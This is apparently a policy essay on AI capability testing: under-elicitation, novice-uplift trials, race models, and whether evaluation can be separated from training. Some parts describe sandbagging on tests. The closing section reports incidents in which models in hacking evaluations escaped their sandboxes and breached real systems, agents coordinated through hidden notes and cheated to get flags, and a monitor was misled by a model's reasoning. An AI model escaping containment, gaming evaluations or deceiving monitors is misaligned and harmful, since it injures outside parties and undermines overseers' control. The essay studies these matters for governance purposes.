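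Criminals can tolerate more failure than armies can. Suppose a model can break into 2 per cent of small businesses' networks. No army would depend on it, but a criminal who tries 500 networks can expect about ten successes and loses little on the other 490. The criminal also doesn't need anyone else's evaluation, because the attempts show how well the model works, whereas a state can't secretly test a warhead a few hundred times.

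A model that acts by itself is a harder case still, because people's doubts about its abilities wouldn't hold it back. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system pursuing goals its developer didn't intend might use abilities that human evaluators had failed to find. So ignorance of a model's abilities protects us mainly from people who need a single, important action to work the first time.

### Abilities that testers missed

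Testers have sometimes badly underestimated a model that was already on sale. In 2024, a set of tests called CyberSecEval 2 found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it exploited 71 per cent of the flaws in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. The model's weights had not changed, and any customer with the same idea could have got a similar result.

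Clear cases of an ordinary user discovering a grave danger the developer had missed are much harder to find. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) summarises a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on five cases of risky biology research with its model Claude. In those cases, people put a released model to worrying uses, but this doesn't show that anyone found an ability unknown to Anthropic. Better evidence that unmeasured abilities exist comes from testers who return to the same model and try harder.

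Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with more computation, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For each model it estimated an 80 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes four times in five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. In a larger exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million.

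A small budget therefore hides what models can do on the longest and hardest tasks, which are usually the ones that matter for safety. It can also distort the trend, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. AISI found that hacking ability had risen about 60 per cent faster over the past year when measured with the larger budget. Its earlier estimate, made with the small budget, was that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. On a trend 60 per cent steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months, and a regulator relying on small-budget tests would have considerably less time than it thought.

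More computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the gains shrink as the budget grows and eventually level off. By its estimate, a developer who cuts training computation to a tenth needs about 25 times as much inference to compensate. So a weak model's hidden ability is limited, and a performance curve that flattens during testing gives some evidence of where the limit is. However, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the apparent limit may come from the way the testers set up the test.

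Tests can also be too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, which take a person up to 12 hours. Those results can't show where the models would start to fail. AISI then built a harder simulated network, but Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it immediately.

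### Trials with novices

The danger from a model includes what it helps people do, as well as what it can do alone. Much of the worry about biological weapons concerns how much a model helps untrained people.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on biology tasks done at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology experiments, did longer tasks with or without the models, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had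 only the internet.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a trial with unpractised users will understate what a more skilful user could do. The models' safeguards did little to stop the novices, 89.6 per cent of whom reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

The results for laboratory work were very different. In the trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without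 them (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes in either group, that comparison could easily have missed a real effect, and the trial contains hints of one. In the trial, 68.8 per cent of the model users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and model users got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence is compatible with no help or a good deal of help, but it makes a fivefold increase unlikely for the models of mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold increase.

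Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that a lack of hands-on skill only partly explained the gap between written and laboratory results. In one task, participants had to choose the correct pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 model users as having asked for the right materials, of whom only 12, or 21 per cent, succeeded. But many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method at their last attempt, and counting only those participants makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41 per cent. Bad advice caused much of the trouble, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

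Rodriguez and colleagues expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. They may well be right, although they can't know how many of the misled participants would have failed the lab work anyway. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a poor defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. At the least, a reassuring result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

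For hacking, there is much less evidence on novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents on competition exercises. The study had one participant and no comparison group, so it can suggest how a novice might learn but can't measure how much the AI helped. This lack of evidence matters somewhat less than it would in biology, because a capable model can do most of the hacking itself.

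### The racing argument for knowing less

None of this gives much support to the idea that we are safer not knowing what a model can do. The best argument for ignorance comes from game theory and concerns what developers know. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and found that the race could become more dangerous when the teams knew more about their own and each other's abilities.

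In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

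Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows anybody's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

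If each team now learns its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2 in equilibrium. A weak team takes more risk because it knows it will probably lose otherwise. The stronger of the two teams wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could then overtake it only by giving up all precautions, which would mean certain disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

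The same formulas give a different order when the teams are less hostile and skill counts for less, so full knowledge is not always the worst case.

| Two teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. In the lower one, however, teams that already know their own strength do better to reveal it.

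Someone who wants to restrict evaluations could argue that testing gives a developer this dangerous knowledge, and that publishing the scores gives it to rivals. But the model leaves out the main reason for evaluating, which is that a real developer has to test its AI to get even a rough idea of how likely it is to cause a disaster. The teams in the model know this likelihood exactly because they choose s themselves.

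Developers also can no longer be kept ignorant of how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers were effectively ignorant of their own strength, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks and can see how well their rivals' products sell. They would keep nearly all of this information under a ban on testing for dangerous abilities. That leaves a choice between private and public knowledge, and which is safer in the 2013 model depends on how hostile the teams are.

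### Later models of the race

Later work qualifies the result about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states instead of companies and assumed that better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In their model, revealing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but gives states that are close more reason to cut corners. In a summary for general readers, *information in risky technology races*, they add that public knowledge can stop a state from starting a dangerous race because it wrongly believes it is behind. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

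*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a lagging state will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up with the leader. So the lagging state does not always take the most risks.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. The game was stylised, and heads of government have more to lose than participants in an experiment. Still, the result supports the idea that news of a rival's lead can make a developer careless, which is a reason to consider who sees a test result and when.

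Other extensions change developers' incentives rather than what they know. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to share extremely large profits, which makes losing less painful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries the option of a moratorium and argues that self-interest could lead them to take it. If either approach worked, developers would have less reason to cut corners regardless of what they knew about their rivals, so keeping them ignorant would add little benefit.

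### What a clean result is worth

The remaining argument against testing is that it falsely reassures people. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used too small a budget, a poor prompt or the wrong task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but never an upper one.

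A clean result is more reassuring when the tests are more likely to catch the ability if it is there. Suppose evaluators think, before testing, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would find the ability 80 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If they would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 15 per cent. Evaluators rarely know how often their tests would find the ability, and AISI's results suggest that with small budgets the rate is often closer to 30 per cent than to 80.

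A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model could do this on a hacking test, leading its developer to put in place weaker security than is needed. They give no estimate of how often sandbagging happens. If it did happen, a clean result could be almost no evidence that a model lacks the ability, and the models best at sandbagging would probably also be among the most capable. Testers can try to bring out the hidden ability by training the model further on the task, but this requires examples of correct answers, as Barnett and Thiergart note, and nobody has those for an attack that no human has thought of.

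Misuse is easier to test for than a model's own bad behaviour. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than criminals at bringing out its abilities, and they can have advantages such as access to a version without safeguards. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. To judge what a model might do by itself, evaluators would have to bring out nearly everything it can do, and no method exists for knowing when they have.

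### Testing less, testing better or trusting tests less

In the example with the 20 per cent chance, a developer who doesn't test is left with 20 per cent. Even the poor test improves on that, as long as nobody treats 15 per cent as zero, so the flaws in tests are a weak reason to run fewer of them. The racing argument is a better reason for discretion over results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how that might work. Companies would give the details to approved government bodies and meet a minimum standard for what they tell the public.

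Bowen and colleagues mainly ask companies to test every model both with and without its safeguards, which they found companies rarely did. Either test alone could lead a regulator to the wrong decision. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look harmless, but if it is highly capable, someone could still use that ability by stealing the model or writing a clever prompt. Conversely, a model may look alarming because it agrees to everything, yet lack the knowledge to help.

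Trials with people need improving as well. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together, as Zhang and colleagues did. It also recommends enough participants to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, on the grounds that missing a real danger in this field is worse than a false alarm. Such trials take months, while new models appear every few weeks, so it suggests predicting uplift from cheaper benchmark scores and saving the trials for spot checks. Benchmark scores would have been a poor predictor in 2025. According to METR (2026), a testing organisation with a staff member who helped to run the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet the novices who had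 frontier models that summer still mostly failed.

Even with better tests, it would remain unclear how much to rely on the results. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that any developer who cites evaluations as evidence of safety should publish the assumptions behind them. The developer would have to justify assuming that its testers had considered all the relevant dangers, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the testers had drawn out all of the model's relevant capabilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

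The requirement to publish assumptions is sensible and would place little burden on developers. The power to stop development is far more drastic, because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't be justified today, especially for models that act on their own. If applied strictly, their rule would halt most work on the largest models, much as a cap on training would. A government unwilling to go that far could still require the tests and treat a good score as one piece of evidence. It would then keep its security rules and limits on access in place even when the testers find nothing.

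## Whether AI testing can be separated from training

A rule that treats tests and training differently has to define the boundary between them. This is true of both a ban on dangerous tests that permits ordinary training and a cap on training that permits tests. The boundary was easier to define in nuclear treaties, because a warhead designer's calculations look nothing like an explosion. But AI developers constantly measure their models during training, and in reinforcement learning the model learns from those measurements.

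### Where developers measure a model during training

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a whole training run in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight language model built mainly for programming and other long tasks. Reflection's staff and software measured it, or smaller versions of it, at every stage.

| Stage | What the developer measures | What happens next |
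|---|---|---|
| Small trial models | Error on held-out text | Staff keep or drop a proposed change to the recipe |
| Pre-training | Error on the training text | Software changes the weights, and staff get an alert if the error jumps |
| Further training on chosen data | Benchmark scores, and how often the model solves sample problems | Staff adjust the mix and difficulty of the data |
| Reinforcement learning | The score of each attempt at a task | Software changes the weights |
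| Reinforcement learning, at intervals | Scores of intermediate versions on tasks kept out of training | Staff see whether new skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks |
| Finished model | Dangerous capabilities and resistance to attack | The company decides on release |

Held-out text is text that the developer keeps out of the training data so that a model can't do well by memorising it. The model reads the text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave a probability of p to the piece that came next, its error on that piece is −log₂ p bits. The error is one bit when p is 1/2 and three bits when p is 1/8.

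Reflection used this error to design the model. Before the main run, it trained a series of small models and recorded how the error fell as computation rose. When someone proposed a change, staff retrained the series with it and calculated how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error. If the old recipe needed 120 units and the new one 100, the change made training 1.2 times as efficient. Reflection treated differences of less than 5 per cent as noise, and kept changes that brought reliable gains without making training unstable or lowering other scores. A ban on hacking or virus tests would not affect these measurements, which probably do more than those tests to make the final model capable.

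Developers also test intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, on tasks that are not in the training data. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), researchers trained a model to write programs with proofs that a computer can check, and tested it on held-out tasks every five training steps. Its average score on these tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500. Its final score on the training tasks was 0.752. Without the held-out tests, the researchers would have overestimated how well the model did on new tasks and would not have known that an earlier version did better.

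Testing does not change a model's weights, but developers can use test results to choose between versions, which improves the model they end up with. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model trained it with different settings and picked the best candidates using evaluation scores and informal checks. A rule that counted only changes to the weights as training would therefore miss part of how developers improve models.

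### How a score changes the weights

The scores in reinforcement learning far outnumber all the other tests. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, running on about 10,500 chips. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic rule for learning from such attempts, which goes back to an algorithm by Williams called REINFORCE:

Δθ ∝ R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

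Here θ is the model's weights, s the task, a the model's attempt and R the score. The term πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, would make that attempt at that task. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), contains one number for each weight, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the logarithm of this probability. Together, these numbers give the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. The change in the weights, Δθ, is proportional to the gradient multiplied by the score, so a high score moves the weights a long way in that direction and a negative score moves them in the opposite direction.

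Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and two ways of fixing a bug, and chooses the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 that probability is one half. The model tries the first way, the fix works, and the attempt scores 1. The gradient is 0.5, so a step size of 0.4 raises the weight to 0.2 and the probability to about 55 per cent. If the attempt had scored 0, the weight would not have moved. Training adjusts Beam's weights, of which there are about 500 billion, on the same principle.

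Developers usually have the model attempt a task several times, then subtract the average score from the score of each attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, report that several wanted tasks the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. A developer can measure these rates only by having the model attempt the task, so it has to evaluate the model on a task before deciding whether to train on it.

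Reinforcement learning uses scores of a model's attempts to adjust the model, so a ban on scoring those attempts would ban reinforcement learning, regardless of who or what gives the scores. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only on tasks that a program can check, while Olmo 3 was also trained with a language model as a judge. Developers could still train a model to imitate worked examples without scoring its attempts. But the software would still calculate how far the model's predictions were from each example, so a ban on every kind of measurement would stop that too.

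But the score doesn't have to be correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, assigned scores at random and found that some models still improved. In one experiment, they started with a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 that solved 13.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, and trained it on its own answers with random scores in sixteen separate runs. It gained 13.7 percentage points on average, and the best run finished at 57 per cent. A slightly earlier checkpoint, trained on the same answers and scores, gained 2.9 points on average. A rule against checking answers would therefore not completely stop this kind of training, but would make it much less useful, because the runs varied widely and a developer would need a test to pick out the good ones.

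### One programming task, used twice

SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tests, consists of tasks made from real bugs that someone reported and a programmer later fixed. A bug of this kind might be a calendar program crashing on 29 February. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) lists the parts of such a task: the bug report, a copy of the project's code, the programmer's fix for reference, a closed environment for running the code, and scripts that run the tests and calculate the score.

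When a developer uses the task as an evaluation, the model reads the report, searches the code and edits a file. A script applies the edit and runs the project's tests. If the leap-year test now passes and the other tests still pass, the model scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The developer repeats this with several hundred other tasks and publishes the percentage the model solved.

When the developer uses the same task for training, the bug report, code, tools, tests and scoring script stay the same, and the model still makes each attempt by running inference. The process differs only after scoring, when the training software changes the weights according to the rule above and moves on to more tasks. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that a model's success rate on such bug-fixing tasks rose from about 11 to about 43 per cent over 60 training steps.

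| | As an evaluation | As a training task |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay the same | Change after each batch of attempts |
| Attempts at each task | Often one | Several, so that the software can compare them |
| A task the model always fails | Informative | Useless until the model improves |
| Records of the attempts | Evidence for the score, which the developer may keep or delete | Material for the update, and possibly for later training |
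| Effect of using the task again | A less trustworthy score if the model has trained on it | More learning, until the task becomes too easy |

The records are the hardest part to regulate. Suppose a developer runs the task as an evaluation in March, keeps the transcripts of the successful attempts, and uses them in May as worked examples for fine-tuning. The March test produced training data, but an inspector watching it would have had nothing to report because it changed no weights. Barber and Denain found that companies already use successful attempts as training examples, and that one good attempt can be enough.

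### Tests sold as training tasks

Developers now reuse tests for training on a large scale. According to *SETA* (2026), SWE-bench established the practice of checking a model's work on real software projects with the projects' own tests, and later collections extended it to reinforcement learning. One of these, SWE-smith, inserts bugs into working programs and offers tens of thousands of tasks, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026). *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reported that there were many tests but too few large training sets, and released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Reflection considered tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-rebench V2 for its model Beam. The company behind GLM-5 built more than 10,000 such tasks of its own (*GLM-5*, 2026).

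Businesses also sell "environments", the simulated workplaces in which a model acts, such as a code project or a copy of a shopping site. Barber and Denain report that buyers can use the same environment and task for reinforcement learning, benchmarking, or producing worked examples. A typical task costs between $200 and $2,000. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, advertises environments for both training and evaluating models. In *RL Environments at Scale*, a talk on the company Prime Intellect's approach, Brown (2025) similarly presents one reusable package of tasks, software and scores for both purposes.

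Suppliers often can't tell what a buyer does with their product. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples, the founder thought it would be "pretty hard to answer". Suppliers also sell some tasks to several companies, since exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. One company could therefore train its model on a task that another uses as a test.

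Developers try to keep test tasks out of training so that test scores are meaningful. Reflection compared the text of each new training task with its test tasks, and dropped the training task if at least 80 per cent of the distinct, overlapping seven-character strings found in either text appeared in both. Reflection acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and translations. So even a company that wants to keep its training and test tasks separate can't be sure it has done so, and an outside regulator would find it even harder to check.

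Evaluations can affect training even if developers never train on them. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers avoid training models that fail safety evaluations, but warn that this may favour training methods that produce models that only appear safe. A company that drops every version that fails a test selects for versions that pass, whether or not they are safe.

### Further training as part of a test

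Testers also sometimes train a model to measure it. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may need permission to fine-tune models to find everything a malicious user could.

Mao and colleagues show how much a test without training can miss. They took two checkpoints of an OLMo model that each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems, and gave both the same short course of reinforcement learning with correct scores. In their best runs, one reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent. An ordinary evaluation before this training would have rated the two as equally weak. If the weights were public, an attacker could do the same training.

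Such a test may also create the ability it is meant to reveal, as critics of intensive elicitation fear. Training with random scores can partly address this concern, because the scores contain no information about which answers are right. If a model improves anyway, much of the skill was probably there already. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random text and used random scores. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one checkpoint rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23 per cent. The training seems to have helped the model use what it had already learned. But this evidence comes from arithmetic, and random scores may not show as clearly whether a model already knew how to recover a virus.

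### Five possible dividing lines

The clearest way to distinguish training from testing is by whether the model's weights change. MIRI's draft treaty uses this criterion to separate training from inference. It covers any run in which a model learns from its scores, however small the run. But a rule would have to count added weights as well as the original ones. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. A developer could otherwise say that such a run had not changed the model.

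This line misses improvements that don't change the weights, such as the software that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking test from 5 to 71 per cent. It also misses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with some of the skills needed for a dangerous task might acquire the rest this way. A ban on tests that change weights would also stop testers from fine-tuning an open model as an attacker would.

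A rule based on subject matter would restrict tasks about viruses or network attacks, but not tasks about calendar programs. It would catch most deliberate attempts to measure or teach a dangerous skill, but it would miss skills that carry over from other subjects. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the model had trained on any search or browsing tasks. Much of its training up to that point had been in mathematics, science and programming. The gain is modest and comes from one run, but practice at fixing software probably teaches a model something about breaking into it.

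Restricting the subjects on which developers may test models would also stop some of the work that makes models safer. To train Beam to refuse dangerous requests, Reflection repeatedly trained a version, searched for prompts that made it answer harmfully or refuse harmless questions, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. The prompts covered every kind of harm in the company's policy. If developers could not test a model on dangerous subjects, they could not find the dangerous requests it fails to refuse.

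A rule could instead depend on whether the model can reach the outside world. This would cover the tests most likely to hurt strangers, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But it would do almost nothing to separate testing from training, because developers do both with and without live connections. A model could learn to attack networks from millions of attempts on simulated ones without breaking the rule. The rule would also stop harmless work that needs the internet. In *MCP-Universe RL*, researchers used live web tools to train a model to search for answers, and its success rate rose from about 22 to about 52 per cent. Developers could switch to copies of websites. Barber and Denain report that a simple copy costs around $20,000 and a good imitation of a complex product perhaps $300,000. One of their interviewees complained that many copies are too buggy to be useful.

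Most people would distinguish testing from training by purpose, since a test is for finding out what a model can do and training is for making it do more. The US government also relies on purpose when it leaves the bombs dropped on Japan off its list of nuclear tests. But that list is a historical record, and nobody gained anything by mislabeling an explosion to get it onto the list. For future explosions, the American and Soviet treaties reduced the incentive to mislabel by giving single civilian explosions the same yield limit as weapons tests.

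AI developers could mislabel their work much more easily. A rule based on purpose would restrict only people who are honest about their plans, and would miss anyone who calls a training run an evaluation or changes their mind after a test. If regulators accepted developers' explanations, the rule would stop little harmless work. If they didn't, a company might hesitate to fix a fault that its own test had revealed, because the fix would make the test look like part of training. Reflection's search for harmful prompts was meant for both testing and training from the start.

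Computation is easier to measure than motive. A high limit would cover large reinforcement-learning runs like Beam's but not most evaluations, which need far less computation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers it defensible to monitor training computation for now, but not permanently, because extra inference can also add abilities. A limit on computation would also miss small fine-tuning jobs, including those aimed at a single dangerous skill. If the limit covered inference as well, it would stop thorough tests on long tasks along with ordinary commercial use.

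### What a rule could say

A change to a model's weights is the best basis for a rule, because it is a fact about what the software did. But a rule covering every such change would be far too broad, since it would include training a model to fix calendar programs. A rule narrowed by subject matter might require permission to change a model's weights, including any added weights, using scores or transcripts from a short list of tasks, such as recovering a virus or breaking into a network. Including transcripts would cover a developer who runs a test in March and trains on the results in May.

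Safety training would need an exception, which need not depend on anyone's stated purpose. When Reflection trained Beam on harmful requests, the scoring software counted a refusal as a success and an answer as a failure. A rule could exempt training that rewards only refusals, and an inspector could check this by reading the scoring instructions and trying them on sample answers. Testers who want to fine-tune a model to bring out a dangerous ability would have to apply for permission, agree to guard the altered copy, and delete it afterwards.

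The other dividing lines between testing and training are better suited to other rules. A requirement to isolate models from the internet should cover both tests and training, because a model can escape during either. A computation threshold can determine which companies must report their runs, but it shouldn't exempt small runs on the listed tasks, since a small run may be enough to teach a dangerous skill. Applicants should state their purpose on the application form, where a false statement could at least be an offence.

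Developers could follow such a rule without changing most of their work, because they could still train on ordinary tasks and run evaluations that don't feed into training. The rule's main weakness is that a model trained on a million lawful programming tasks could become very good at hacking, and only a limit on general training would prevent that.

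## Harm done by tests and the laws that already limit testing

A model can attack someone's computer during a test even if the test doesn't change the model's weights. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Britain's AISI all disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during hacking tests. These cases are the best evidence so far of how much harm tests can do, but most of that evidence comes from the organisations responsible for the tests, and Anthropic has already withdrawn part of its first account.

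### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it explained that the models ran without the usual filters on hacking requests, in an environment closed except for an internal service from which they could install software packages. That service could reach the internet.

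The models found previously unknown flaws in the service and got online through it. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to their own tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's full account from late August, reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for other systems. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that its public models or datasets had changed, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

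The trouble had started in May, during training by reinforcement learning. Agents (copies of a model that each work through a task alone) began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and some used it to reach the internet. One team noticed this in late May, but when the service crashed under the load on 4 July, the managers handling the problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. A ban on hacking tests would probably have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have been training models that could get round its controls.

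The choice of tasks made matters worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Most of the agents had already worked out the flag by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring program also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

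Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

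OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. So the incident is a poor guide to how the same models behave for ordinary customers. But because those protections are off in a test environment, it needs stronger security than a product does.

### One testing firm and four developers

The testing company Irregular built an exercise to test whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a medium-sized company's database. Its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

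After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model had broken into real systems in six runs, all of which involved Irregular's test environments. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued.

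Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

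Anthropic wrote in July that these attacks were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the network was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

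This reversal is a reason for caution about any developer's early explanation of why its model did something. Anthropic also found in testing that a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

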